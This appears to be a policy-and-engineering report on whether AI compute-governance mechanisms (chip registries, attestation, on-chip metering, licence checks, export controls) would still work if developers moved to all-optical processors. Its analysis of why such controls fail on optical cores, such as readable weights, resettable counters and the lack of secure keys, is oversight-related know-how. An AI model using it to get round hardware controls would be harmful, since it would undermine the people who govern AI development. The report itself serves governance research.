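# Would AI chip governance survive a shift to all-optical processors?

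## Chip-based AI governance and computing with light: the basics

Compute governance means steering the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by monitoring or controlling the hardware it runs on. Most proposals concern AI accelerators, which are chips that do the arithmetic of neural networks quickly. They assume that an accelerator is a digital electronic chip, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) Nvidia designs. An optical processor does some or all of the same arithmetic with light. It is all-optical if the signal also stays as light from one stage of the calculation to the next. The question is which of the rules and mechanisms for electronic accelerators would still work if AI developers moved to all-optical ones.

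### Why hardware became the target

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are information, and once they are public anyone can copy them. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites this episode and argues that four properties make computing hardware different.

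Hardware is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. Most such buildings are easy to find on satellite images, though an owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial site. Hardware is also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can keep other people off it, and a chip busy with one user's work cannot do another's. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations per second each one performs. A few firms also dominate the supply chain. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC relied on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and which only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

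Rules on high-end data-centre AI chips also cover so few chips that they can leave the rest of the chip market almost untouched. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, cite an estimate that these chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) grants that the chokepoint logic fitted the Cold War, when physical hardware almost entirely determined computing power, but argues that it transfers less and less cleanly to AI. Optical processors raise a narrower doubt, that hardware could stay as important as ever but no longer be the kind the rules describe. Sastry and colleagues do not discuss this case, but it would probably affect their four properties differently. Excludability would probably survive, because it comes from a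 chip being a physical object, and an optical processor is one too. Quantifiability looks more fragile, because the usual measure is the operations per second of a digital chip. The concentration of supply might not carry over either, because it lies in the factories that make today's electronic chips.

Proposals that build on these properties fall into six families. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes 20 mechanisms and rates how close each is to use. The ratings in brackets are Ansari's, as of April 2026.

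- Registry and identity: each accelerator carries a unique identifier, and a register follows it from factory to scrapyard (near-term).
- Location checks: a chip answers a coded challenge from servers at known places, and the delay puts an upper limit on its distance from them (near-term, in software).
- Metering and licensing: a chip counts its own operations, or slows down or stops when a time-limited licence runs out (needs research and development).
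- Workload verification: a developer proves to an outsider what a training run did, without handing over the model (needs research and development).
- Export control: a government restricts the sale of chips above a performance threshold (in use).
- Control of chipmaking: governments watch or restrict the factories and machines that make the chips (in use, at least for equipment).

Location checks, metering, licensing and workload verification mostly rely on a hardware-enabled mechanism, a function in or beside a chip that reports the chip's location or use, or limits its use. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) notes that such a mechanism already keeps unauthorised applications off Apple's iPhone, and that Google uses one to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Export control and control of chipmaking, the families already in use, need nothing inside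 the chip. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as on-chip metering, are the least mature. A move to optical processors would therefore disrupt some existing mechanisms and others that nobody has built yet.

### How light does the arithmetic

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, which training has fixed, and then applies a nonlinear function to every result:

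$$z = \sigma(Wx)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $W$ the matrix, $\sigma$ the nonlinear function and $z$ the output. Multiplying by an $N \times N$ matrix takes $N^2$ multiply-accumulate operations, each one multiplication followed by one addition, and these make up nearly all the computation. The nonlinear function takes little computation by comparison, but the network needs it because two matrix multiplications in a row equal one multiplication by another matrix, so a stack of linear layers can do no more than one layer.

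In an optical processor the input starts as a laser beam. A splitter divides the beam among several waveguides, which are channels on the chip that carry light much as wires carry current. A modulator on each waveguide then sets the strength of the light wave to one of the input numbers. The light waves next enter the optical core, the part that uses light to compute.

One common core is a mesh of Mach-Zehnder interferometers. In each interferometer two waveguides meet at a beam splitter, which mixes their light half and half. They run separately through phase shifters, which delay a wave by some fraction of a cycle, and meet again at a second beam splitter. Waves that arrive in step add up, and waves that arrive out of step cancel. Gosciniak (2026), in *Programmable recirculating bricks mesh architecture for photonic neural networks*, writes each part as a 2-by-2 matrix acting on the pair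 of waves. The beam splitter $B$ and the pair of phase shifters $P$ are

$$B = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{bmatrix} 1 & i \\ i & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad P = \begin{bmatrix} e^{i\phi_1} & 0 \\ 0 & e^{i\phi_2} \end{bmatrix}$$

where $i$ stands for the quarter-cycle shift that light picks up when it crosses from one waveguide to the other. Multiplying the three stages together gives

$$BPB = i e^{i(\phi_1+\phi_2)/2}\begin{bmatrix} \sin(\delta/2) & \cos(\delta/2) \\ \cos(\delta/2) & -\sin(\delta/2) \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \delta = \phi_1 - \phi_2$$

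The factor in front shifts both outputs by the same amount, so it can be ignored here. What matters is $\delta$, the difference between the two delays. Suppose an operator sets it to about 73.7 degrees. Then $\sin(\delta/2)$ is 0.6 and $\cos(\delta/2)$ is 0.8, and if waves of strength 1 and 2 enter, the outputs are

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & -0.6 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 2.2 \\ -0.4 \end{bmatrix}$$

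(The minus sign means the wave is half a cycle out of step.) This is a complete matrix multiplication, with four products and two sums, done in one passage of light through a piece of glass-like material, without a transistor switching for any of the products. The number of operations depends partly on convention. McMahon (2023), in *The physics of optical computing*, remarks that a single half-and-half coupler arguably performs two multiplications and two additions, depending on how one defines an operation and a component.

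An ideal interferometer only redistributes light. In the example the total power is $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$ going in and $2.2^2 + 0.4^2 = 5$ coming out. A neural network's weights obey no such restriction, so designers use a standard result of linear algebra, the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into three:

$$W = U \Sigma V^\dagger$$

$U$ and $V^\dagger$ preserve total power, so meshes of interferometers can produce them. $\Sigma$ scales each channel up or down, which requires attenuators or amplifying material. A standard mesh for $N$ channels contains $N(N-1)/2$ interferometers, or 6 for four channels and 2,016 for 64. Every splitter loses a little light. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (2025) finds that the loss grows exponentially with the depth of the mesh, and that matrices larger than 100 by 100 can be built with ultra-low-loss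 components.

Other optical cores use diffraction. Light spreads out from every point of a patterned layer and reaches every point of the next one, so the wave arriving at any given point is a sum of all the waves that left, with weights set by the pattern. McMahon cites experiments in which about 500,000 pixels performed about as many multiplications in one pass of light. Those pixels belonged to a spatial light modulator, a kind of programmable screen, but a manufacturer can also fix the pattern permanently in a surface, so that the device's weights can't be changed. Either type of core may have further capacity, because light of different wavelengths can share the same hardware without interacting. Bente, Taheriniya and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multidimensional photonic computing* that each wavelength can carry its own data, so one core can work on several inputs at once.

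The nonlinear function is the hard part, for the same reason: light beams barely affect each other. *Illuminating the Future* (2025) distinguishes two ways round this. In the optoelectronic way, a photodetector turns the light into current, a circuit applies the function, and a modulator writes the result back onto a fresh beam. In the all-optical way, the light passes through a material whose response depends on brightness. A saturable absorber, for instance, soaks up much of a weak beam but grows more transparent as the beam gets stronger. Its output is

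$$I_{out} = T(I_{in}) \cdot I_{in}$$

and because the transmitted fraction $T$ rises with the input intensity $I_{in}$, doubling the input more than doubles the output.

After the last layer, a photodetector turns the light into current, and an analog-to-digital converter turns the current into numbers. A plain detector measures only power, so it would register 4.84 and 0.16 in the example above and lose the minus sign. Recovering the sign requires a detector that also measures the wave's phase.

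These conversions are the reason engineers want to stay in light. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*, model the power that a converter draws as

$$P = F \cdot 2^{b} \cdot f$$

where $b$ is the number of bits per reading, $f$ the number of readings per second and $F$ a constant for the quality of the converter. One extra bit of precision doubles the power. A 64-channel core does 4,096 multiply-accumulate operations for every 64 numbers written in and 64 read out, which is a good bargain if the data go in and out once, and a much poorer one if they do so at every layer.

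### Three machines that share a name

Writers use the word "optical" for machines that differ in how much electronics they retain and what those electronics do, which is the difference that matters for governance.

A hybrid optical processor uses light for matrix multiplications and electronics for the rest. Between layers, signals undergo electro-optical conversion, which here means conversion in either direction between electricity and light. Zhu and colleagues stress that "the optical core never operates in isolation", because its speed and efficiency depend on the converters and memory around it.

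In an all-optical processor for inference (using a model after it has been trained), the whole pass through the network happens in light. Electronics supply the input, set the weights and read the result. *Spatially Parallel All-optical Neural Networks* (2025) similarly defines such networks by their end-to-end processing of optical signals. Recent examples include the design in *High-capacity computing with self-rectification nonlinear optical neural processor* (2026), which alternates diffractive layers with all-optical nonlinear ones, and LightGen, the image-generating chip that Chen, Sun and colleagues describe in *All optical synthesis chip for large scale intelligent semantic vision generation* (2025).

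A fully optical computer also uses light for memory and control, so no electronic part holds data or controls what runs. Kissner, Del Bino and colleagues (2024), in *An All-Optical General-Purpose CPU and Optical Computer Architecture*, built a 2-bit demonstration processor based on this approach. It keeps short-lived data as pulses travelling along a waveguide, and its design stores longer-lived data in a material similar to that in rewritable DVDs.

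The phrase "without electro-optical conversion" therefore normally describes the path of the computation, not the whole machine. In *Photonic computing chips under the speed-complexity trade-off*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) carefully speak of keeping "the main computation" in the optical domain. Kissner and colleagues say that their device still needs electronics for powering lasers and for tuning. In the computing cluster they envisage, the host machine that distributes the programs need not be optical. With an electronic host, even that cluster would not strictly count as a fully optical computer.

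Usage can be looser still. In *Deep Learning with Coherent Nanophotonic Circuits*, Shen, Harris and colleagues (2016) proposed what they called a fully optical neural network. In their experiment, though, they trained the weights on a conventional computer, held the phase shifters at their settings with a 240-channel voltage supply, and performed the nonlinear step in electronics. A later chip from the same line of research performs that step on the chip itself. According to MIT EECS's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency*, its nonlinear units divert a little of the light to photodiodes, which turn it into current. One of the chip's designers nevertheless describes the signal as staying in the optical domain until the final readout. That is a fair description of the main beam, but it would mislead a regulator who wanted to know whether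 the chip contains any electronics.

The answer to the governance question therefore depends on the type of machine. None of these optics papers discusses regulation, so what follows is inference from how the machines work. A hybrid processor converts its data to electronic form at every layer, where a mechanism that counts or checks operations could attach. In an all-optical inference processor, such a mechanism could reach only the inputs, the weights the operator loads, and the outputs. In a fully optical computer, it might have only a power cable and some tuning circuits to attach to. Regulators would then be left with controlling the sale and shipment of the machines, counting them, and inspecting them.

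### Three answers

Little published work addresses the question directly. Ansari describes the on-chip mechanisms in terms of electronic accelerators, down to the number of transistors in a proposed security block and the performance counters on Nvidia's H100 GPU. The nearest policy analysis, *Controlling Light* from the think tank CSIS, is about whether light-based chips could help China get round US export controls, and does not consider mechanisms inside the chip. Any answer therefore has to combine governance research with optics research, and this report marks claims that go beyond both as inferences. Three answers deserve detailed discussion.

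All-optical processors may be too far off to matter. McMahon judged high-performance general-purpose optical processors out of reach, and CSIS said optical computing could be decades away. On this view, regulators should design rules for the electronic accelerators that developers use, and revisit them if optical processors catch up.

Governance mechanisms built into the chip might fail, because a meter, a licence check or a signed reply needs digital logic and a secret key, and the mesh of interferometers that the light passes through has neither.

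The mechanisms could instead move to the remaining electronics. Hybrid and all-optical inference processors still need a host computer, memory, converters and laser drivers, and a regulator could require the key, the meter and the licence check to be built into those components.

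## The view that all-optical processors are too far off to matter

Regulators can ignore all-optical processors for now if the processors are many years from competing with electronic accelerators and the rules can change before then. There is good evidence that they are many years away, at least for training large models. It is much less clear that governance could catch up in time, because it relies on hardware that also takes years to develop and deploy.

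### What the demonstrations did

The chip that MIT EECS announced in December 2024 is a useful baseline. Bandyopadhyay, Sludds and colleagues first described it in *Single chip photonic deep neural network with accelerated training* (2022). It has three layers of six channels each and 132 adjustable parameters. It told spoken vowels apart using six numbers that describe the resonances of the speaker's voice. After training on 540 examples, it classified 92.7% of 294 new ones correctly, the same share as a digital model with the same number of weights. Each input took about 435 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to pass through the chip.

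That is very fast, but the chip did not save energy. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues estimate that it used up to 9.8 picojoules per operation. Nvidia's A100, a GPU released in 2020, needs about 1.3 picojoules at its rated speed and power. Most of the optical chip's energy went into small heaters that hold the interferometers at their settings. The chip also uses electricity in its nonlinear step, where current from photodiodes changes how a small ring-shaped resonator responds to the main beam.

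*Nonlinear Photonic Neuromorphic Chips for Spiking Reinforcement Learning* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of chips from Xidian University in China that together perform one layer of a network in 320 picoseconds, without a photodiode. Light passes through a 16-channel mesh of interferometers and then enters 16 small lasers, each with a section that absorbs weak light. Each laser fires a pulse only if the incoming light exceeds a threshold. The mesh achieves 1.39 trillion operations per second per watt, or about 0.7 picojoules per operation. The system has 272 parameters (256 weights and 16 thresholds), more than any other photonic chip with an optical nonlinear step in the team's comparison.

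The tasks were to balance a pole on a moving cart and to swing a pendulum upright, both in simulation. The chips did not control either one live. The network that chose the moves had three weight matrices, and only the middle one, a 16-by-16 matrix, ran in light. The researchers recorded 200 situations for each task, sent the middle layer's inputs through the chips, and returned the results to software for the last layer. For the cart, 22 of the 3,200 laser responses were wrong. The final outputs were 98.5% accurate for the cart and 98% for the pendulum. According to *Photonic Chips Run Neural Networks Entirely in Light, With 320-Picosecond Latency* (2026), a news report on the version in the journal *Optica*, the two chips are still separate parts joined by an optoelectronic test set-up.

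LightGen, the image-generating chip from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is much larger because it uses diffraction. It has more than 2 million photonic neurons, according to *All-optical chips for large-scale intelligent vision generation* (2026), a summary by the photonic-chip company Lightelligence. A finely patterned surface spreads out the light from an input image. The light then enters an array of optical fibres that each transmit only one shape of beam, so each fibre reduces its patch of light to one brightness and one phase. In one experiment, the result was a 100-dimensional description of the image. A second optical stage turns the description into a new image.

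LightGen produced 512-by-512-pixel images of animals and performed about as well as digital models such as Stable Diffusion on specific tasks. Lightelligence puts LightGen's speed at 35,700 trillion operations per second and its efficiency at 664 trillion operations per second per watt, both more than a hundred times the A100's. LightGen still relies on an electronic modulator for its input.

The most ambitious result so far comes from a team at Tongji University in Shanghai. Its paper, *High-capacity computing with self-rectification nonlinear optical neural processor*, reports 98.07% accuracy on handwritten digits with no electronic processing after the light reaches the camera. For harder images, the team added a small electronic layer at the end. The team then put its optical modules into two transformers, the type of network behind current language models. One, with 201 million parameters,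 sorted photographs into 1,000 categories with 82.4% accuracy. The other, with 117 million, wrote short stories that an AI judge preferred to those of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in most valid comparisons.

These transformers are hybrids, however. The optical modules do 81.8% to 99.5% of the arithmetic, but electronics still handle the attention scores, the normalisation and the choice of the next word. Attention is hard to do optically because it multiplies two sets of numbers that both depend on the input, whereas an optical core usually multiplies the input by weights set beforehand. The language model has fourteen blocks, and the signal has to pass through electronics in every one. It is also unclear how much of either transformer ran on physical light. The team trained them through a software model of the optics, and the paper's methods describe one laboratory bench with one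 nonlinear crystal.

The closer optical processors have come to running the models that governance targets, the more electronics they have used. Demonstrations that compute entirely with light are still small. *All-Optical Neural Network by First-Photon Detection* (Darji, Kumar and Huang, 2026) presents a single-layer network, trained on images of digits, that gets its output by detecting individual photons. Some "all-optical" systems in the news don't compute with light. The one described in *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough* (Zhang, 2026) carries data between standard electronic chips.

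Fully optical computers are further behind. The 2-bit processor of Kissner and colleagues comes from Akhetonics, a German start-up that Kissner runs. *Let there be light*, a page from Germany's innovation agency SPRIND, dates the demonstration to February 2024. When the company raised €6 million that November, TechCrunch reported that it planned to deliver its first commercial product in mid-2025. PIC Magazine's *Akhetonics raises €6 million for all optical processor* put the first full-scale processor "in the coming years". The company is targeting customers in aviation, defence and networking, according to *Akhetonics Raises $6.3M for All-Optical Digital Processor*. None of those markets needs a machine that can train a language model.

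### What the speed figures count

LightGen's 35,700 trillion operations per second is hard to compare with a GPU's rating. *Optical Neural Networks Should Be Evaluated by Function, Not Only Physics* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains that Chen and colleagues calculated the figure by treating the linear diffractive layers as one matrix that connects every input pixel to every output pixel. For a device with a million pixels at each end, that method counts a trillion multiplications per image, whether or not the task needs them.

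Chen and colleagues also measured the time and energy per image, and compared them with those of an established digital image generator running on an A100 at similar quality. This is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how anyone counts operations. But they trained the digital model separately and gave it different inputs, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the optics contributed. The A100 is also several generations old.

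To see how much the counting method can matter, Ma and colleagues examined a different optical image generator, which Shiqi Chen, Aydogan Ozcan and three co-authors had described in *Nature* in 2025. In that system, a digital network with 3.3 million parameters turns random noise into a pattern, light carries the pattern through one diffractive layer, and a camera records the image. Ma and colleagues replaced the optical part with ordinary digital modules, retraining the whole system each time, and scored the resulting images of handwritten digits by a standard measure on which lower is better.

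In simulation, the optical part scored 92.9. A digital network with one hidden layer of 256 units scored 91.0, and a small convolutional network with 75,000 parameters scored 35.7. The digital networks that matched the optics needed between 0.56 and 1.05 million operations per image, while the original team had estimated that simulating the light would take 58 million. Crediting the optics with 58 million operations would therefore overstate its useful work by a factor of 50 to 100.

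This is one system on an easy task, so LightGen's figures wouldn't necessarily shrink by the same factor. But the problem is common. Ma and colleagues examined 16 recent papers on optical computing, including those on LightGen and the *Nature* generator, and none replaced only the optical part with a standard digital module to compare the two. Four made a weaker version of this comparison on at least some tasks.

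The largest claims are projections. Lightelligence says that LightGen could in theory reach 5.69 billion trillion operations per second with a faster modulator, about 160,000 times the measured figure. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *New optical chip can help advance generative AI* (2025) likewise separates the measured hundredfold gain from a theoretical gain of seven orders of magnitude. The projection shows that the electronics limit the system's speed. To reach it, they would have to supply inputs around 160,000 times faster, and converting and moving all that data would add to the system's energy use.

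### Why it is hard to build bigger ones

Weak nonlinearity is the oldest obstacle. Bente and colleagues note that photons do not interact at the power levels analog computation uses, so a nonlinear step needs either electronics or very intense light. The Tongji team used intense light and a crystal that doubles the frequency of infrared light, much more efficiently where the beam is bright. A filter then removes the unconverted light, so dim pixels go dark. The laser's average power is at most one watt, but each pulse carries 10 nanojoules and lasts 150 femtoseconds or less, which makes the peak power about 67 kilowatts. This setup is possible on a laboratory bench, but fitting thousands of them into a data centre would be much harder.

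Loss is worse in deep networks because it multiplies. If a stretch of the chip loses $L$ decibels, the fraction of light that gets through is

$$T = 10^{-L/10}$$

The MIT chip loses 10 decibels, so a tenth of the light survives. The connection between the fibre and the chip accounts for 2.5 decibels, leaving 7.5 for three layers, or about 2.5 per layer. Sixty such layers in a row would lose 150 decibels, which would reduce a one-milliwatt beam at this wavelength from about 8 million billion photons per second to about eight. Optical amplifiers can restore the beam, but they add noise and use power. The Xidian design might get around this because each laser emits a fresh pulse for the next layer, but the mesh in front of the lasers still loses 13 decibels, or 95% of the light.

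Noise and limited precision are harder to avoid. A digital circuit restores every signal to a clean 0 or 1, while an optical core usually carries continuous values, so errors pass from one step to the next. When Xiang and colleagues loaded a trained weight matrix onto their mesh for the cart task, the loaded matrix had a similarity of 0.83 to the original, where 1 is a perfect copy. Their system still did well because they then retrained the rest of the network to compensate for the flawed layer. That is practical for a network with three weight matrices, but a company that serves a large model from thousands of chips would not want to retrain it for each one. Ma and colleagues know of no demonstration that analog optical hardware can run arbitrary deep networks reliably.

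Heat makes the precision problem worse. Temperature changes how fast light travels through a waveguide, so a chip that drifts in temperature computes with the wrong weights. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues kept their chip within 0.004 degrees of its set point, but matrices programmed without correction still matched their targets with a fidelity of only 0.90. Correcting for stray heat, loss and manufacturing errors raised this to 0.987. The heaters that set the weights also use power continuously. The Xidian mesh draws about 1.8 watts for 256 weights, so a million weights at the same rate would need about 7 kilowatts. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues expect that mechanical phase shifters, which need almost no power to hold a setting, could eliminate most of this power use.

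These optical systems are also much smaller than large language models. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, nearly 4 billion times as many as the Xidian system and about 5,000 times as many as the larger Tongji transformer. The Xidian mesh takes up 19.55 square millimetres, or 0.076 square millimetres per weight. At that density, a trillion weights would cover about 76,000 square metres of chip, roughly ten football pitches. Diffractive cores are far denser. LightGen's published figures imply an area of about 136 square millimetres for its 2 million neurons. But its neurons are not equivalent to the parameters of a digital model, as Ma and colleagues point out, and many diffractive surfaces have fixed weights.

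Engineers would not build a ten-pitch chip but would reuse a smaller core, loading new weights each time, as GPUs do. This requires a large, fast memory. At one byte per parameter, a trillion weights fill a terabyte. No optical memory comes close to that capacity, so the weights would sit in electronic memory and pass into the optical core through converters. Even the Xidian experiment was limited to 200 samples per task because the electronic board that fed the chips did not have enough memory for more.

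Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* (2025) is useful evidence because the company has built a photonic processor. It describes scalable memory as an unresolved problem for the future of computing in general. It also presents the processor as long-term research, while the company's current business is connecting chips.

Training may be the obstacle that matters most for governance. The usual method, backpropagation, works backwards through a network to find how each weight affected the error, and for this it needs intermediate values that an all-optical processor never measures. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues used a method that needs only the final output. They nudged all the parameters $\Theta$ at once by a small random amount $\Delta$, then by the opposite amount, and compared the errors $\mathcal{L}$:

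$$\nabla_{\Delta}\mathcal{L} = \frac{\mathcal{L}(\Theta+\Delta)-\mathcal{L}(\Theta-\Delta)}{2\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

If the error fell in one direction, they moved the parameters that way and repeated the process with a new random nudge. This worked for 132 parameters. But each repetition measures the change in error along only one direction, so training billions of parameters would probably take far too many repetitions. The Xidian team trained its network in software first and used the chips only for adjustment, and the Tongji team trained with a software model. Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese researchers may have solved optical computing's biggest headache*, describes a "digital twin" that lets researchers train AI for an optical system without using the real hardware. This makes training more convenient, but it moves the work onto electronic computers, where existing governance proposals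 can cover it.

The sceptics' case is therefore strong for training and for fully optical computers, but weaker for inference with a fixed, modest-sized model, where optical demonstrations are already fast. A regulator who cares mainly about large training runs could reasonably expect them to stay on electronic chips for many years.

### Governance hardware is slow too

Waiting is a problem because governance mechanisms take years to develop and deploy. Published estimates put the development of on-chip mechanisms at between 18 months and four years, and wide deployment at about four years more, since new chips have to replace old ones. If serious work began in January 2027, the mechanisms would be widespread between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. They would then have to stay useful for some years to be worth the effort. Whether optical processors matter to governance therefore depends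 on what they will be able to do in the second half of the 2030s, and today's prototypes are weaker evidence about that period than about the next few years.

Developers' roadmaps don't settle how far off all-optical processors are. The Xidian team plans a 128-channel version, which would have 16,512 parameters if the design stayed the same, about 60 times as many as now. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues projected that a three-layer chip with 256 channels would perform 19,700 trillion operations per second at 14 femtojoules each, including the driver electronics. This would be a remarkable accelerator, but it would hold fewer than 200,000 parameters at a time, and the projection depends on phase shifters and modulators that their chip did not have. Chen told Zhang that LightGen could be "further scaled up", but the published report gives no date. *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass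 US chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Lightelligence have also opened a laboratory for light-based AI chips.

Extrapolation doesn't help much either. The parameter count of the largest such chip roughly doubled between the MIT preprint of August 2022 and the Xidian preprint of August 2025. At that rate, it would take about 95 years to reach a trillion parameters. But this estimate rests on only two data points, and the planned 128-channel chip would achieve almost six doublings at once. Investment could also change the pace. Ma and colleagues count more than $4 billion invested in optical computing start-ups as of May 2026.

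AI-assisted engineering is the best reason to doubt the long forecasts, including McMahon's and the "decades" that CSIS thought possible. Several of the obstacles are partly problems of design and calculation, such as laying out a mesh with less loss, correcting for stray heat, or finding a training method that tolerates noise. AI systems can work on these in simulation, at a scale no optics group could staff. But to develop a better nonlinear material or an optical memory, somebody has to make samples, measure them and learn to manufacture them in volume. Each round takes weeks or months however good the design is, though AI might reduce the number of rounds. Forecasts made before 2026 probably give too little weight to AI's help, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much time it would save.

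AI could also help people who build governance mechanisms. A meter or a licence check is digital logic, which engineers already know how to design and test, so AI could shorten its development at least as much as that of optical processors. It would speed up deployment less, because chips are replaced only as fast as factories make new ones and owners buy them. Optical processors face the same delay, so even if a competitive one appeared in 2030, electronic accelerators would do most of the world's AI computing for several years afterwards.

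All-optical processors could cause a problem even with a small market share. Compute governance has to cover even a single developer who wants to avoid it, and that developer might accept an expensive, awkward machine that no cloud company would buy. For now, such a developer has much easier options, such as smuggled or rented GPUs, which is a good reason to build the mechanisms for electronic chips first. But it doesn't justify choosing mechanisms that would be useless after a shift to optical processors if versions that would still work cost about the same.

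## The view that mechanisms built into the chip would fail

Most of the mechanisms that researchers propose for AI accelerators need a count that changes as the chip works and digital logic that can check a signature. Many also need a secret key that the chip's owner cannot read. An optical core normally has none of these, so it could not meet a rule that required such mechanisms in every accelerator. How much regulators would lose depends on the mechanism and on whether it works on electronic chips.

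### Attestation

An attestation is a signed statement from a chip about its identity, software or state, which a remote party can check. Nvidia already ships this function because customers who rent GPUs want evidence that the GPU is genuine and that nobody has altered its software to copy their data. The evidence depends on a root of trust, a secret key and checking circuit that the manufacturer builds into the chip.

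*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how this works on the H100 and its successors. Nvidia stores a key in each chip's fuses, tiny links that a manufacturer can permanently burn. When the chip starts, it loads its firmware (the built-in software that runs the hardware) only if Nvidia signed it. The hardware then blocks changes to the firmware until the next reset. On request, the chip takes digital fingerprints of its firmware and settings and signs them with a private key. The remote party checks the signature with the matching public key and compares the fingerprints with reference values from Nvidia. Altered firmware gives a different fingerprint, and nobody can sign a false report without the private key.

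Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs release the keys for their encrypted connections only after attestation succeeds, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Nvidia offers this check for anything from one GPU to a worldwide fleet. A regulator could use the attestation reports to confirm which chip it was dealing with and whether a metering or licensing program was still running on it.

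An optical core would have trouble keeping the secret. The only information in a mesh of interferometers is its weight matrix $W$, and anyone who can use the mesh can read the matrix out. Take the two-channel example from the first section. Light of strength 1 in the first channel alone gives

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & -0.6 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{bmatrix}$$

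which is the first column of the matrix. Lighting the second channel gives the second column. A 64-channel mesh would give up all 4,096 of its weights after 64 such measurements, provided the detector also measured phase. Adding a nonlinear step would make the weights harder to recover, but designers choose those steps to suit neural networks and not to resist attack.

The core would also have to calculate signatures exactly, because a correct check rejects a signed message if even one bit has changed. An analog optical core makes small errors that a neural network can tolerate but a signature cannot. If a signature check took a thousand steps and each step came out right 99% of the time, the whole check would come out right about once in 23,000 attempts.

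The optical core also has no firmware. An external controller sets the phase shifters in a mesh, so a report on the core's software would actually describe the controller's. If a manufacturer has fixed the weights in a patterned surface, there is no software to fingerprint and no start-up when a fingerprint could be taken.

### Metering

GPUs already measure much of what a regulator might want to know. Ansari lists the H100's performance counters, which track arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, traffic on the chip's connections and power. Programmers use them to find out why a program is slow. The counters are poor evidence because users can reset them, as O'Gara and colleagues point out.

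Nvidia also disables the counters in its full confidential mode. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, someone who could read them might infer what another customer's program was doing. A development mode leaves the counters on but lacks the full mode's protection. So even chips that have both the cheapest meter and the strongest form of attestation do not currently run them together.

A meter that regulators could trust would need a counter that only goes up and keeps its value when the power goes off. Saving every change to permanent memory would be slow and wear the memory out. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count at intervals, perhaps hourly, with a capacitor that holds enough charge to save the latest value if the power fails. For rarer events, such as activating a licence, the chip could burn one fuse each time.

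A typical optical core has no equivalent of any of this, because using the core does not change it. Light passing through a mesh leaves the phase shifters' settings unchanged, and apart from a little warming, the core is in the same state whether it has handled one input or a billion. A photodiode that received some of the light, like those on the MIT chip, could detect that the core was in use, but it produces a current, and an electronic circuit would have to turn that current into a count.

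Optical memory might eventually do the counting, since a material that each pulse of light altered slightly could in principle keep a tally. But the material that Kissner and colleagues plan to use for storage is rewritable, so the owner could change the tally, as with today's performance counters.

Ansari compares three designs for on-chip meters. The first adapts the existing counters, which is cheap but, in Ansari's judgement, the weakest against a determined adversary. The second spreads thousands of small circuits across the chip. The third puts the meter in a guarantee processor, a separate secure processor sealed in with the accelerator. An optical core has no counters to adapt and no transistor logic to hold the small circuits. The guarantee processor is separate from the accelerator's arithmetic, so it depends less on how that arithmetic works.

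### Licences and off-switches

A meter can limit a chip's use if the chip stops when its allowance runs out. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version called offline licensing, which manufacturers might deliver as a firmware update. The regulator signs a small licence file that identifies one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles. Petrie's sample licence allows $10^{15}$ cycles, about a week for a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second.

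When the chip starts or uses up its allowance, it looks for a new licence in its memory. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence's serial number is higher than any it has used before, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key. It then records the serial number, so the owner cannot reuse the licence, and runs until the allowance reaches zero. The chip never has to connect to the internet, because the owner can request licences separately and load them.

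In Petrie's version, a chip without a licence does no computing. Ansari describes a RAND scheme in which the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance, so a day's work would take more than three months.

Both versions assume a digital chip. Petrie chose clock cycles partly because "All AI chips can keep track of clock cycles", but a typical optical core has no clock. The modulators and detectors around it determine how many inputs it handles per second, so slowing the core means slowing its modulators.

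Dimming the laser would instead reduce precision, leaving the number of operations per second unchanged. If a beam delivers $n$ photons per reading, that number varies randomly by about $\sqrt{n}$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is also about $\sqrt{n}$. Cutting the light to 1% would reduce that ratio tenfold, a loss of about 3.3 bits of precision. Some all-optical designs, however, would stop working. The lasers on the Xidian chip, for example, fire only above a threshold that very dim light would not reach.

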